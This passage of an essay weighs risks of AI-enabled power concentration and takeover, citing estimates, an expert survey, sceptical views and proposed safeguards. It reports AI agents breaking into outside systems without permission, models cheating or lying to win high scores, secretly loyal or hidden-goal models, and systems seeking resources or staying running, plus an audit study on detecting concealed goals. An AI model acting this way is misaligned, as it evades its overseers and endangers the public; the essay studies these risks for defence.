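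Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and in the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts alone add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, this is because a company's own government can notice its growing power and block it. The essay *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* similarly predicts that a government will take superintelligence from a private company on the pretext of national security.

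The disputes between companies and governments so far fit this reasoning, since governments were usually in the stronger position. But a government can act only if it sees what is happening, and a secretly loyal model would be dangerous because officials might buy it and rely on it. A government could also be too dependent on a company to act against it, as American officials apparently were on SpaceX in 2025. Chinese firms own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, which is a reason to lower the estimate for the route through an autocracy, but not to dismiss it, because their models have stayed close behind the leaders.

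These numbers are largely one person's judgements. The post says the ranges are wide and mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can reveal mistakes, but it can also magnify small ones. A route with four steps, each 70% likely, has a 24% chance. Few people could say with confidence whether such a step is 60% or 80% likely, but the route's chance is 13% if each step is 60% likely and 41% if each is 80% likely.

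Others guess very differently. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the probability that the present course leads to stable autocracy above 50%. The post supports this with a simulation in which the opportunity to prevent it ends around 2027, and says it is probably wrong in specific ways. There are no past cases against which to check either number.

A survey of many experts avoids relying on one person's judgment, though the large one described here covered a different question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts anonymously gave ratings and reasons, and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each of 24 kinds of risk, they divided their probability among five levels of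 harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". If governments and organisations took no extra measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. "Power centralization" was one of the 18, and also among the five risks with the highest expected severity. With practical countermeasures, it was one of only five risks that stayed above 10%.

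The categories came from an earlier catalogue of AI risks, whose definition of the power category is broad enough to include an unfair share of the benefits. If a group of companies used AI to overcharge the world by $100 billion, less than a thousandth of a year's output, that could therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody had seized a government. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different harms, and that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. The study is good evidence that many specialists worry about concentrated power, but it can't confirm or refute the 23%, which concerns a different event over a much longer time.

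### AI that obeys no controller

The 23% covers only futures in which AI does what its controllers want. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer broke into outside computer systems without permission, sometimes without the developer noticing at the time. If far more capable systems behaved like that, someone could own the computers without controlling them.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks this is a serious possibility. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks that if people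 built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip".

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's short-term view, which is that without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The estimate does not cover whether such systems would try to do so or succeed. Like the 23%, it is one person's judgement, although he has worked on the problem for over a decade.

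Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to the way people describe such incidents. It disclaims any special knowledge of AI and says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That may be right, but the danger does not depend on volition. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a system can seek more resources or try to keep running simply because this helps with its task.

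AI could also become a centre of power without rebelling. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. The term describes what these systems do, such as screening job applicants and approving loans, and the paper does not claim that they are conscious. The proposal draws attention to decisions that nobody reviews, but it could also give owners an excuse. A bank might blame the fourth actor for refusing a loan, even though the bank's directors set the system's objective.

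### Reasons for doubt

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence will suddenly transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish what AI can do in a test from its power to change the world, and think people can withhold that power even as AI does better on tests.

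This is a strong argument against scenarios in which a small lead turns into world domination within months. It is less reassuring about a coup in a single country, which would require AI to transform only the security forces and a few ministries, not hospitals and law firms. A frightened ruler might adopt AI there much faster than a factory owner would. Gradual disempowerment could also happen slowly. Drago and Laine's argument would apply once AI had replaced most workers and officials, even if that took 40 years.

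Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In late 2025, models were still slightly worse at forecasting than the best humans. An AI outdid professional canvassers in the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, but nobody has shown that a chatbot can persuade a soldier to commit treason.

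Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why all of these safeguards would fail. An optimist could also argue that a ruler with the wealth of a superintelligent economy could keep everyone comfortable at almost no cost to himself.

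Researchers who worry about entrenchment can reply that dictatorships have usually ended when the dictator died, lost a war or lost the support of his guards. Machines that never change sides could replace the guards, and a dying ruler could order them to serve his chosen heir. A regime could still lose a war unless it ruled everywhere, so the reply is much stronger for a world government than for a national one. Even a generous ruler's subjects would have no way to object if he or his heir became less generous.

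Breakthrough Journal argues more generally that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that their remedies are less novel and less sweeping than alarmed people suppose. This seems right about coups. Constitutions, independent courts and officers who swear loyalty to the law already exist to prevent them, and most of the proposals for AI try to preserve the protection they provide.

### Safeguards and their costs

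Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to make rules against using AI to seize power, build models that follow them, and check models for secret loyalties. They also want several bodies to have access to the best systems. They think governments should buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that one secret loyalty could not spread through an entire army.

Checking an AI model for hidden aims can work under good conditions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. An army that buys a model would often have only the fourth team's level of access. The model also had no superhuman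 skill at hiding its goal, and the teams knew there was something to look for.

A model that refuses to take part in a coup has to be able to refuse an order, which makes it less attractive to generals. The appeals court in Washington accepted the fear that a model might refuse orders as a reason to exclude Anthropic. The ability to refuse also adds to the risk of AI that no one controls, since a model that judges which orders are lawful has some discretion that it could misuse. One partial answer is to give people that discretion, for example by requiring officers from separate commands to approve the use of force inside the country, so that plotters would again need some human helpers.

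Laws alone may not be enough. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rules that nobody has the power to enforce. He wants a balance of power in which no person or small group can dominate the rest, and new ways to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation. He also wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, though he admits this is in tension with some of his other principles. *Liberty by Design* proposes that legislatures and courts use AI themselves, because they could not otherwise keep up with an executive that has superintelligence. This would help only if the executive did not control whoever supplied their systems. The White House accord of September 2026 does little to provide such checks because, as Görgen complains, it leaves the audits to the companies' own boards.

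The most disputed proposal is to give as many people as possible access to powerful AI. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that wide access gives defenders the tools to protect their own systems. It adds that competition between several closed models is much safer than having a single laboratory, and that open-weight models provide further protection. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

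Wide access also helps criminals and terrorists, and how much this matters depends on whether other people can stop them. Suppose each holder of a powerful system has a 5% chance of abusing it. If there are three holders who decide independently, and any two can together block the third, someone could seize power only if at least two abused their systems. The chance of that is about 0.7%. But if nobody can block the abuse, such as the release of a new disease, any one of the three is enough, and the risk rises from 5% with a single holder to about 14%.

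The example favours sharing most abilities widely and restricting a few, which is close to Ball's view that only a small category of risks requires collective action. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. People who expect that kind of model soon will want a longer list of restrictions, and whoever enforces the list will gain power. The calculation also assumes that the three holders are independent. If they are companies that all have to obey the same president, a president who wanted to seize power would face one holder instead of three.
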